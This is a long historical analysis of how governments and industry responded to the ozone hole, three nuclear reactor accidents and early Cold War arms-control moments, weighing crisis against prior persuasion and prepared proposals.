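CFCs came into use in the 1930s and spread to refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics because they are stable, non-toxic and non-flammable. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, concluded that this stability made CFCs a threat to the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and frees chlorine. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used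 up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, and CFC manufacturers disputed the theory.

American politicians acted on it anyway. Congress opened hearings before the end of 1974, and in 1975 a federal task force recommended restrictions if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed its assessment. The market moved even faster, as Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) describe in *There's Money in the Air*. Johnson Wax, a large consumer products company, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other companies followed, putting at risk as much as a quarter of the CFC business of DuPont, the world's largest producer. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in all but essential aerosols.

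A theory only four years old had led to a national ban, with no accident and no measured damage. This counts against Friedman's claim that only a crisis produces real change, unless the alarm over spray cans was itself a "perceived" crisis. Spray cans were also easy to replace, which helped. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, points out that companies could already offer roll-on deodorants and pump sprays, and that Rowland and other scientists campaigned for the ban.

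The campaign then stalled. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the rules to other uses of CFCs and eventually banning them, and manufacturers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist. The proposal had little chance even without their opposition. Reports from the National Academy in 1982 and 1983 put the likely loss of ozone at 2–4%, down from earlier estimates of 10–15%. The Reagan administration was unsympathetic to more regulation, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Persuasion had been enough to remove CFCs from products with cheap alternatives, but not from refrigerators.

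### A mandate two months before the hole

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) drew up a research plan in 1977 and set up a negotiating group in 1981. The group discussed a first draft convention in 1982 and the first specific proposal to control CFCs in 1983, according to the United Nations history *Protecting the Ozone Layer*. Countries that had met informally at Canada's invitation put forward another proposal in 1984. Governments could not agree on controls, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed them to little more than doing research and sharing information. But the Vienna meeting also adopted a resolution that allowed UNEP to start negotiations on a protocol, a supplementary treaty with binding controls. Burgess (2015) writes in *Benchmarks* that this resolution made immediate action possible once the hole was known, although he also thinks controls had made little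 progress before then.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues reported in *Nature* that ozone over their Antarctic station in early spring was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the figures looked implausible. American and Japanese satellites had missed the loss because their software rejected readings so far from what the models predicted.

The dates below set the policy decisions beside what scientists knew about the hole at the time.

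| Date | Policy | Evidence about the hole |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention and mandate for protocol talks | Not yet published |
| May 1985 | | The British paper appears, with the cause unsettled |
| September 1986 | DuPont accepts international limits on CFCs | Scientists dispute the cause |
| December 1986 | Protocol talks open | Still disputed |
| April 1987 | Draft text with a freeze, then cuts of 20% and 30% | Early signs that chlorine plays a part |
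| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol | A large expedition is still taking measurements |
| October 1987 | | The expedition's findings point to chlorine |
| March 1988 | DuPont announces that it will stop making CFCs | The Ozone Trends Panel blames CFCs and reports losses over the northern hemisphere |

The ozone hole cannot have caused the decision to negotiate. It also did not lead to the rapid adoption that the crisis-and-proposal account predicts, since the treaty came 28 months after Farman's paper. The negotiating mandate was a prepared proposal only in a limited sense, because governments had a forum and a procedure ready but no agreed measure.

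### What the hole changed

The case that the hole mattered rests mainly on what happened in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe write that the policy stalemate broke while scientists were still arguing about the hole's cause. That spring, environmental groups called for immediate cuts in production, and Lee Thomas, the new head of the EPA, said that society could no longer afford to experiment with the atmosphere. Maxwell and Briscoe think the image of a "hole" attracted attention that a declining trend never could have, and they call it a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one. Grundmann also thinks the word mattered, because people had previously pictured the ozone layer as a fabric slowly wearing thin. Robert Reinstein, a trade official who negotiated several articles of the treaty, recalled the discovery as "one of the big events affecting the negotiations" in an oral history published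 by ADST, which records American diplomats' recollections.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, disagreed. In his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) said that during the talks most scientists considered the hole an anomaly, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes. The models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years at existing levels of emissions, and the available readings showed less ultraviolet radiation reaching the ground. He concluded that the treaty was "preventive action on a global scale" and not a response to harmful events.

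A document from the time supports Benedick, who was speaking eighteen years later about his own greatest success. A White House file in the Reagan Library's *330 – Stratospheric Ozone* contains testimony that the EPA drafted for Thomas in May 1987. Thomas was to explain that the agency's risk assessment and the decisions made so far assumed that too little was known about the hole to blame CFCs or to draw conclusions for the rest of the globe.

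In the same paragraph, however, Thomas was to cite early evidence that chlorine played a role as a further reason for "timely and effective actions". Officials were using the hole in their arguments even though they left it out of their calculations. Benedick's testimony and the draft show that the hole was not the scientific basis of the treaty. It remains unclear whether ministers would have accepted such costs based on unproven models if they had never heard of the hole.

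The ozone hole probably had its effect on scientists, journalists, environmental lawyers and officials more than on the general public. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes a world "struck with fear" in 1985. But Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* cites an American poll from December 1987 and January 1988 in which ozone depletion ranked 14th of 28 environmental problems. Fewer than half of those asked expressed serious concern, and they worried more about farm runoff and contaminated tap water. The poll came three months after the signing, when some people may have thought the problem solved, so it can't show how worried they were in 1986. It still makes it unlikely that voters forced the US government to act.

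This also makes it an unusual focusing event. The hole was unexpected and pointed to greater harm, but the news came out in a scientific journal and alarm grew over the following year. Hardly anyone lives under the hole, so scientists had to explain why it mattered. Haas described this kind of case, in which an expert finding is itself the shock.

Other pressures, which did not depend on the hole, were building at the same time. Growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the fall in aerosol use, and world production of CFCs was rising by several percent a year. According to a National Academies volume, this growth was one of the main reasons for the renewed interest in controls. A federal court had also set the EPA a timetable for deciding whether to regulate CFCs further.

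### Why DuPont changed sides

The chemical industry had resisted controls since the 1970s, so some writers attribute the treaty mainly to DuPont's switch to supporting international limits in September 1986.

DuPont had sound commercial reasons to support worldwide regulation. The American aerosol ban had left its factories with spare capacity, and CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade. European companies could still sell CFCs for spray cans, and Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs, with fewer competitors able to make them. But nobody would buy them while ordinary CFCs were available. In early 1987 the EPA convened a panel of chemists, engineers and toxicologists, who concluded that the obstacle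 was the lack of a market, not technical difficulty. They thought only worldwide regulation could create that market.

The profit motive does not explain the timing, though. DuPont had identified the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. It spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. DuPont then shelved the work and kept opposing regulation for years. The political scientist Karen Litfin, quoted in Dialogue Earth, compared the problem to "a chicken-and-egg situation", in which substitutes needed regulation and regulation seemed to need the promise of substitutes.

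In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, tested the effect of growing production, using models and assumptions similar to those of a recent international assessment. Almost every scenario showed a significant loss of ozone, and senior managers accepted their advice that production should not rise above its existing level. By that summer, Steed and the director of the industry alliance also believed that the United States would impose strict rules unless industry acted first. A worldwide treaty would at least bind their European rivals too.

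About 150 scientists produced the international assessment, which American agencies organised with UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization and European partners. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, gives such assessments much of the credit. *Governing the Invisible Commons*, by Epstein, Pérez and colleagues, summarises his 2003 book as arguing that scientists broke the diplomatic deadlock once their assessments had enough authority to change how governments and companies behaved. DuPont's modelling is good evidence for this, because the company's own staff reached the same conclusion even though it had every reason to look for flaws in the science. The fear of American regulation came more from politics, including alarm over the hole. Maxwell and Briscoe give weight to both that alarm and profits, and the evidence does not show which mattered more to DuPont's managers.

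European governments were harder to persuade. Benedick recalled that company executives often served on their delegations, and that his team once came across an official European Community instruction typed on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. The two sides also disagreed about what to limit. The Europeans wanted to limit only production, which would have let them keep supplying their own markets by cutting exports, which were about 40% of their output. The Americans wanted to limit each country's net supply. Reinstein said he and a European official worked out a compromise over dinner to control both. Neither man's instructions allowed him to propose it, so they got a Swedish delegate to do so.

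Countries would probably have agreed on some treaty even without the ozone hole, given the mandate, the growth in emissions, the court's timetable and DuPont's interest in equal rules for its competitors. It might have taken longer and done less. DuPont was asking for a cap, and the European Community would accept a cut of no more than 20%.

### How 20% became 50%

The United States had opened with a much larger demand. In November 1986 it called for an early freeze on CFC emissions, then a gradual reduction of as much as 95%, with regular reviews of the science. The EPA played a large part in writing this position, drawing on a five-volume risk assessment by its own staff. It also worked with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and NASA to help the State Department explain the science to officials from other countries.

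*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) draws on more than 35 interviews and the files of UNEP and the State Department. It describes an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers in several countries. Its members collected the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them form their policies. They persuaded individuals and also gained control of some decision-making channels. Haas thought their most important achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, because this changed the situation for every other government and company.

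The documents support much of this. EPA staff wrote the background reports, scientists briefed diplomats, and DuPont had its own atmospheric scientist, McFarland. But Haas counted sympathetic policymakers as members of the community, so his claim that the community influenced policy is partly true by definition. He also did his interviews between 1988 and 1990, when the treaty was already a success and people had reason to remember having helped it.

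A comparison with Europe gives some independent evidence that news of the hole was not enough to make governments support stricter controls. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic could read about the hole at the same time, and British scientists had discovered it, yet Britain was one of the more reluctant governments. Haas notes that the small committee preparing the European position could support stricter controls once Britain had rotated off it, though Britain could still block a decision in the full committee. Experts had more control of the issue in Washington than companies did, while the reverse seems true of the European Community. However, the comparison does not show that the experts made the difference, because industry's interests also differed. The aerosol ban had given American producers a grievance that European producers did not share.

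The strongest evidence of persuasion comes from a dispute inside the Reagan administration. According to the National Security Archive (2024), which published many of the documents, officials from several departments began in early 1987 to reopen questions about the science and the cost of controls. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, led the opposition. His group objected mainly to the second stage of the proposed cuts, which would raise the total from 20% to 50%. The State Department and the EPA thought a treaty limited to 20% might be worse than none, because it would give the false impression that governments had done enough.

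Both sides had to argue about projections. In a May 1987 draft, the EPA estimated that uncontrolled growth in CFCs would cause 105 million additional skin cancers among Americans then alive or born by 2075, and 2 million additional deaths. A worldwide freeze would prevent 92 million of those cancers, and a 50% cut would prevent 97 million. Most of the benefit came from the freeze, which hardly anyone in Washington opposed, so the case for a 50% cut rested on preventing another 5 million cancers.

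The president's Council of Economic Advisers had no stake in ozone policy and belonged to an administration hostile to regulation. It had doubted that regulation was wise, but changed its mind that month after doing its own analysis. The Council estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would avoid about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. A further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives and also appeared to be worth the money. Benedick later wrote that the study dismayed the opponents and swayed some officials who had not taken a side.

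President Ronald Reagan met his advisers on 18 June and wrote in his diary that he did not yet have the answers. By 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. The National Security Archive calls what happened in between "something of a mystery", though it thinks the economists' study must have played a major role. Benedick credited George Shultz, the secretary of state. Shultz's department had warned that failure would embarrass the United States abroad and lead to one-sided controls at home, since the courts were likely to make the EPA act. Bills in Congress added to the threat of such controls. When Senator John Chafee asked at a hearing whether his bill had helped in the negotiations, Benedick said yes.

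The ozone hole has only a small part in this record. It may have made everyone involved take the subject more seriously, but the EPA left it out of its risk assessment and the economists argued from deaths and costs. The 50% cut also has no clear origin in the science. EPA officials said in 1986 that only an immediate cut of 85% would stop chlorine from accumulating. The 50% came from bargaining between the European offer of 20% and the American opening position, so it does not appear to have been a proposal prepared in advance for a crisis. A UNEP working group had it in a draft by April 1987.

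Grundmann has argued that no single cause explains this outcome. In *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, Grundmann (1998) rejected both DuPont's search for profits and an expert consensus as sufficient explanations. In *Ozone and climate*, Grundmann (2006) added that governments agreed to strict controls while the science was still uncertain, and gave more weight to pressure from leading countries and a public expectation of action. His argument fits the 50% cut well. To win in Washington, experts only had to convince the economic advisers and a few senior officials that waiting was the more expensive choice, which they could do before the science was settled.

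### From a cut to a phase-out

The treaty froze CFC production at 1986 levels from 1989 and required a 50% cut by 1998, with ten extra years for developing countries that used few CFCs. It also required regular scientific reviews, as the Americans had asked in 1986, and allowed governments to tighten the controls after them. When the evidence changed, governments therefore already had a way to respond. Parson (1998), in *The Montreal Protocol*, considers it an adaptive regime, meaning that its members accept from the start that they cannot know everything they will need to do.

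About two weeks after the Montreal Protocol was signed, scientists announced that an Antarctic expedition had found high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal loss of ozone so far. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that had re-examined the earlier measurements, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. The loss was happening over North America, Europe and Japan, and the models behind the treaty had not predicted it. Benedick told the Senate that the panel implicated CFCs "beyond dispute". Grundmann disputes this for the global decline because he thinks the panel agreed on the trend but not on its causes.

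DuPont's response suggests that evidence could change a company's position within weeks. In February three senators had asked the company to stop making CFCs, and in early March its chairman refused. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records that the company reversed itself three weeks later. McFarland had been the panel's only industry member. As soon as it reported, he and Steed recommended ending almost all production, and senior managers agreed within a week. The company's interest in selling substitutes did not change during March, so the panel's findings best explain the timing.

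They explain less about why DuPont was able to agree. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company made its real choice in 1986, when it turned towards substitutes, and that the announcement only sped up the change. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. This may be true, but by then the company had been preparing for a market in substitutes for two years. It also knew that the panel's findings would soon bring stricter rules, and one of its vice-presidents wanted it to move first and get the public credit.

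Other governments followed. The EPA called for a total ban in September 1988, and the twelve members of the European Community agreed to one in March 1989. The parties to the treaty met in London in June 1990, where they adopted a full phase-out by 2000 and a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. The United States later brought its own deadline forward to the end of 1995, after DuPont encouraged the EPA to go faster.

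Industry largely determined how quickly CFCs were phased out. The treaty's technical panels brought company engineers together with government experts to judge which uses of CFCs could end and when. Reinstein remembered chemical company staff sitting behind him during negotiations so he could turn round and ask them questions. Some users gave up CFCs without waiting for DuPont. Electronics manufacturers, who had used them to clean circuit boards, switched to water-based cleaning or found ways to avoid cleaning the boards, which took away the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Falkner argues that such decisions shaped the later amendments as much as governments did, because negotiators relied on companies to tell them what was feasible.

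The Montreal Protocol also covers methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying pesticide used mainly on strawberries and tomatoes. In *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, Gareau (2010) found that governments delayed its phase-out. He calls the treaty a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers, who could make money from the change, and thinks the success with CFCs depended heavily on that opportunity.

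## Reactor accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Three famous reactor accidents show how governments respond when the same kind of shock recurs, which one-off events like Sputnik and the ozone hole cannot. Governments took all three to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which promotes civil nuclear energy and publishes safety standards for it. After a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the agency's members agreed only to voluntary guidelines. After the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, they adopted two binding treaties within five months. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, they adopted a non-binding action plan, although Fukushima had the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale of nuclear accidents.

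### A risk study that the regulator had just disowned

At Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Very little radioactivity got out, but about 140,000 people left the area, according to The Option Space, an AI governance blog that has studied past disasters as possible precedents for AI.

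President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. Its report that October led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, to change its rules on operator training and emergency planning and to pay more attention to human error. Kemeny's commission also recommended replacing the regulator's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter kept the five and gave their chairman more power.

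The regulator could have learned about the risk of this kind of accident from a study it already had. In 1972 its predecessor had asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the risk from American reactors, and his team's *Reactor Safety Study* came out in 1975. The team started from a fault, such as a leaking pipe, and traced the chains of further failures that could end in a melted core. Multiplying the probabilities along a chain gives its likelihood. For example, if a leak happens once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency pumps fail one time in 100, a leak with no working pumps should happen once in 100,000 years. The estimate is too low if a single fault can cause both failures. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on.

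The study's summary, which compared the danger from reactors to the danger from meteorites, drew heavy criticism. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its numbers. The regulator withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a small leak and human error wrecked a reactor at Three Mile Island. The inquiries that followed urged the regulator to make more use of Rasmussen's method. In 1988 the regulator asked every operator to search its plants for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and most used a version of his method.

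This only partly fits the account in which a crisis leads officials to adopt a prepared proposal. Rasmussen had produced an analysis, not a measure that officials could adopt, and its use spread over more than a decade. Still, the regulator reversed its attitude to the study after the accident, although the study had not changed. Besides putting people under pressure, the accident probably persuaded them as evidence, because it followed a pattern that the study had singled out.

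### An industry institute that spread abroad

American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. They designed it after the Three Mile Island accident, so it was not a prepared proposal, but they had a motive to act quickly because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. The institute wrote operating standards, inspected plants and tracked each plant's performance. It had no legal power to punish utilities and relied instead on managers' dislike of doing worse than their peers.

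The American institute had been running for more than six years by the time of Chernobyl. After that accident, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which began work in 1989. The Option Space describes the institute as the association's template. The two bodies use much the same methods: operators review one another's plants, share performance data and meet to compare practice. They also had people in common, including William Lee, the head of Duke Power, who was the institute's first chairman and later the association's first president.

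In this case, a response to one accident was already available as a model when the next occurred. But operators abroad were copying a working organisation rather than a design on paper, and they could ask American colleagues how well it worked. It is hard to say whether the design or those contacts mattered more. The association also took three years to set up, so its founders did not depend on an opportunity that lasted only months.

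### Voluntary guidelines before Chernobyl

The idea of an international agreement on nuclear emergencies predated Three Mile Island. Watanabe, in *Multilateral conventions*, traces it to a 1959 IAEA assistance plan, a 1963 Nordic agreement and model agreements that the agency circulated in 1967. IAEA members also worked on a general treaty in the 1960s. They gave it up as unattainable, according to the agency's lawyers in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006).

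Three Mile Island revived the idea by showing how much help a damaged plant needs. Within two weeks, the number of technical staff on the site had grown from 10 to almost 2,000. When the IAEA later asked governments about their own preparations, 44 of the 56 that replied said they might need outside help after a major accident. These figures come from *International Response To Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (1985), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited the American government for Congress. According to the report, the State Department began pressing for a binding treaty on emergency assistance in 1981. Its officials wanted to settle in advance who would direct foreign experts, who would pay them and who would be liable if their advice made things worse. They also asked whether a country had any duty to tell others about an accident.

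Some European governments doubted that they needed a treaty. As a compromise, 54 experts from 31 countries met in Vienna in June 1982. They accepted the substance of the American position but recommended publishing it as guidance, because a treaty could take a long time. The IAEA issued guidelines on assistance in January 1984 and on notifying neighbours in January 1985. Soviet experts took part in the meetings that produced both sets of guidelines.

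Three Mile Island led to no treaty because most governments did not want to be bound, even though American officials had found a gap in international law and had a text to fill it. In May 1985, less than a year before the Chernobyl explosion, the State Department told GAO that many countries saw such a treaty as an intrusion into their domestic affairs, and that it saw no prospect of imminent change. This contradicts The Option Space, which argues that there was no treaty because the accident exposed no gap in the law.

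That letter is unusually good evidence because its writers did not know an accident was coming. It shows that years of expert meetings had produced agreement on a treaty's terms but not the will to sign one.

### What the 1986 treaties took from the guidelines

The Soviet authorities said nothing when reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, and the authorities admitted the accident only after Swedish pressure. On 21 May the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to have two treaties drafted, one on early notification and one on assistance. Experts from 62 countries met on 21 July and agreed on both texts by 15 August. The agency's General Conference adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The notification treaty came into force a month later and the assistance treaty in February 1987.

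The drafters could work this fast partly because they had earlier guidelines to build on. The table compares the main provisions of IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) and IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) with the treaty texts in IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986).

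| Subject | Voluntary guidelines | 1986 treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents to report | An actual or possible release that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | The same test, ending in the same phrase |
| Whom to tell | Neighbouring states, if they have made an arrangement | The IAEA and any state that the accident may affect |
| What to tell them | Seven kinds of information, from the time of the accident to the weather | All seven, plus the cause and the expected behaviour of the release |
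| Who directs foreign helpers | The state that asked for help, though the helpers' own leader runs the team | The same |
| Who pays | The state that asked for help, unless both sides agree otherwise | Helpers may offer their services free, and should consider the needs of poorer countries |
| Duty to help | None | None, but a state must answer a request promptly |

The assistance treaty also covers every other subject in the 1984 guidelines, including confidential information, legal immunity, customs duties and how to end a mission. Its preamble mentions the IAEA's work on the guidelines. The notification treaty has no such acknowledgement, but its definition of a reportable accident and its list of information are too close to the 1985 guidelines for coincidence. The crisis-and-proposal account predicts this kind of match, down to particular phrases. GAO's 1988 report *Nuclear Power Safety*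 similarly describes the treaties as the result of most members seeing the need, after Chernobyl, to make the existing guidelines binding.

The drafters left out some of what the experts had recommended. The 1985 guidelines had advised neighbouring countries to plan together, hold joint exercises, use compatible standards for protecting the public and prepare to evacuate people across borders. The treaties leave such matters to separate agreements between governments.

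The hardest argument in the summer of 1986 was over whether states had to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Prepared text had saved the negotiators time on everything else, but the guidelines had not settled this question. The American expert said that until the day before the texts were agreed, he had been instructed to oppose any mention of weapons. The negotiators compromised by adding an article saying that states "may" report other nuclear accidents, and the Soviet, American, British and Chinese experts each indicated that their governments would do so voluntarily.

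Italy's expert refused, for a different reason, to join the consensus on the article about reporting accidents. That article required a state to report an accident only if radioactivity might cross a border and matter for safety there, and the state where the accident happened would judge both. According to GAO, other governments also worried that a country could still delay as the Soviet Union had. So the phrase the drafters took from the guidelines may have weakened the treaty in the situation that had prompted it.

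This case fits the crisis-and-proposal account better than any of the earlier ones. Governments had refused a binding agreement for two decades, but after Chernobyl they adopted a text closely based on one that experts had already written. Persuasion also contributed, since the meetings of 1982 to 1984, which Soviet officials attended, had settled most of the technical and legal questions. But it had not convinced governments to accept a binding agreement.

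The treaties were also cheap. They required no country to alter a reactor, admit an inspector or send help.

### The same crisis without a safety treaty

Chernobyl also prompted more demanding proposals. No IAEA team had ever inspected the reactor, and some members wanted compulsory international inspections. An expert group proposed turning some of the agency's safety standards into binding minimum rules. By then the IAEA had published about 60 codes and guides on the siting, design and operation of nuclear plants, but in a 1983 survey only nine countries had formally endorsed them or used them as legal requirements.

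Many governments, including the American one, opposed binding standards as expensive, impractical and a threat to national sovereignty. American officials also feared that countries would agree on only the weakest standards acceptable to all. The IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), written for the same conference that adopted the two treaties, reaffirmed that each country was responsible for the safety of its own reactors. Governments did not adopt a treaty on nuclear safety until 1994.

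Both sets of measures responded to the same accident and fallout and involved the same organisation and governments, yet one became law in five months and the other took eight years. They differed somewhat in readiness, because nobody had turned the safety codes into a draft treaty, and GAO noted in 1988 that there was still no specific proposal. They differed more in what they required of governments. A country could promise to report accidents without changing its plants, but binding standards might have forced it to rebuild or close some.

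### Why Fukushima ended in an action plan

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. IAEA members endorsed an action plan that September, about as quickly as they had adopted treaties after Chernobyl in 1986, but the plan was voluntary.

Fukushima led to no new treaty, probably mainly because the easy ones already existed. Japan told the IAEA about the emergency on the first day, under a system that governments had built after Chernobyl. The remaining problem was how well countries designed and regulated their own plants, and they had always resisted binding rules on that. Yukiya Amano, the head of the IAEA, suggested that the agency check a tenth of the world's reactors at random, but the action plan only encouraged countries to invite reviewers.

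Other countries also had less to fear from the accident itself. Much of the fallout drifted over the Pacific, and they measured only traces of it, whereas after Chernobyl, governments across Europe found contamination on their own farmland.

In 2013 Switzerland proposed a binding amendment to the 1994 treaty that would have required countries to build new reactors to prevent large radioactive releases and upgrade old ones towards the same standard. The United States and others objected, and in 2015, almost four years after the Fukushima accident, the parties adopted a non-binding declaration with similar aims. The same objection had defeated binding standards in 1986, soon after Chernobyl, which weakens the argument that the Swiss proposal failed because it came too long after the accident.

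Readiness may have mattered more within individual countries. Germany closed eight reactors soon after the Fukushima accident and legislated to shut the rest by 2022, although no German reactor had failed and no significant fallout had reached the country. A 2002 law had already set Germany on course for roughly that date, and Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only months before the accident. Returning to a familiar plan, with the support of a large anti-nuclear movement, was much easier than inventing a new one. As with Sputnik, the effects of readiness and persuasion are hard to separate, because the movement that kept the plan alive had also spent decades convincing voters and politicians.

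### What three accidents cannot separate

Clear attribution cannot explain why Chernobyl produced treaties and Fukushima did not, because everyone knew where each accident had happened. The IAEA's existence cannot explain the difference either, since the agency existed during all three accidents, but it may have helped governments reach agreement once they wanted treaties. The Option Space argues that without the agency the treaties would probably have taken years. This is plausible, because both sides in the Cold War already used the IAEA as a forum and it had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers on its staff.

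The effect of Soviet openness is harder to judge. The original secrecy gave other governments their best argument for a duty to notify. Mikhail Gorbachev then called for an international safety regime, in a statement that the IAEA dated 20 May, the day before its board ordered the drafting. Soviet experts gave a detailed account of the accident in Vienna between 25 and 29 August, which won them goodwill. But the drafters had finished both treaties ten days before that meeting began, so they had needed Soviet willingness to negotiate rather than full disclosure. The treaties could have had little value if the Soviet leader had refused to take part, so openness may have been necessary, but Japan's cooperation in 2011 shows that it was not enough.

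The remaining factors are cross-border harm and a ready text. After Three Mile Island, the Americans had a willing sponsor and soon had a text, but the accident did no harm abroad, and they got guidelines. After Chernobyl, which did harm other countries, a text was ready and governments signed. This suggests that a text alone was not enough. The accidents cannot show whether harm alone would have been, because none caused serious harm abroad when no text was ready. The dispute over safety standards comes closest, but the cost to governments explains that delay as well as the lack of a text does.

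The earlier accidents also affected the responses to later ones. Three Mile Island led to the guidelines and the American institute, which made the response to Chernobyl faster. The Chernobyl treaties then closed gaps that Fukushima would otherwise have exposed. If Three Mile Island had spread heavy fallout over Canada in 1979, governments would have had only the abandoned draft and model agreements of the 1960s. The speed of their response would then have been much clearer evidence of how much the later guidelines mattered.

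## Nuclear arms control, where persuasion often came before crisis

After Chernobyl, European governments could measure the fallout on their own farmland. Officials in charge of nuclear weapons had no such experience to learn from, because no two countries had ever fought a nuclear war. Adler argued that they depended on theories about how one might begin, which a network of American strategists and scientists supplied. In his account, the American government adopted the network's ideas as its negotiating position, and Soviet officials came to share them. The two governments then wrote them into the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles.

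That treaty came almost ten years after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and the two governments came close to war. Two smaller agreements came within a year of the crisis. One set up the hotline, a direct communications link between Moscow and Washington, and the other banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. All three agreements involved the same two governments and many of the same experts, but only the two smaller ones came soon after a crisis.

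### A theory of arms control finds its way into government

In the mid-1950s, most campaigners against nuclear weapons wanted to abolish them, while many military planners wanted to be able to win a war with them. Between about 1958 and 1960, the people Adler studied worked out a third position. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician at the RAND Corporation, which worked mainly for the air force, had found that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers at their bases. The economist Thomas Schelling argued more generally that if each side's weapons are easy to destroy, each gains by firing first and knows that its opponent does too, so a false alarm could start a war that neither wants. Weapons that can survive an attack remove the reason to fire first. Enemies could therefore share an interest in agreements that made a first strike pointless, even if both kept their weapons.

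Physicists reached similar conclusions through government work. Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at MIT, had been staff director of the Gaither panel, whose plan for fallout shelters Eisenhower rejected after Sputnik. In a passage Adler quotes, Wiesner recalled that the study convinced him no defence could prevent enormous loss of life if the Soviet Union kept trying to match American efforts. Three years later he became President John Kennedy's science adviser.

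Soviet officials first encountered the new thinking in November 1958, at a Geneva conference on preventing surprise attack. Johan Holst, a Norwegian analyst whom Adler cites, found that Western delegates often expected to persuade the other side by logical argument. The conference ended after five weeks without an agreement.

Kennedy's election improved the group's access to the American government. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, names nine participants in a Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control that met around 1960. By the end of 1961, four of them held senior posts under Kennedy: Wiesner, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, the State Department's chief lawyer Abram Chayes and its head of policy planning Walt Rostow. Kennedy had not hired them mainly for their views on arms control. Rostow, for example, was best known for his work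 on economic growth. But their arrival gave the theory defenders in the White House and the State Department before the Cuban crisis.

According to Adler, most senior officers found the theory "odd" because it seemed to imply that American weapons should perhaps not be aimed at Soviet forces. Adler's history comes partly from people with a stake in it. He cites Schelling's personal recollections and thanks him for comments on the article.

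### A hotline that both governments had already proposed

Schelling had been pressing for better communication between the two governments since about 1960, and in 1961 he led an official study group on accidental war that recommended a direct link. It did not take an expert to think of such a link, though. Jess Gorkin, editor of the magazine *Parade*, had called for one in an open letter to Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in March 1960.

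By the summer of 1962, both governments had included improved communications in their official plans for general and complete disarmament, which had almost no chance of adoption. The American draft of April called for "rapid and reliable" links between heads of government, and Soviet amendments in July included something similar.

The crisis showed how slow the existing channels were. Khrushchev's long private letter of 26 October took most of a day to reach Kennedy in full, and in the last two days of the crisis the Soviet government broadcast its messages by radio to save time. In December the United States proposed a direct link as a separate measure. The Soviet Union announced in April 1963 that it would accept one without waiting for disarmament, and negotiators signed the agreement on 20 June. They chose teleprinters over telephones because written messages are easier to translate accurately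 and leave time for thought.

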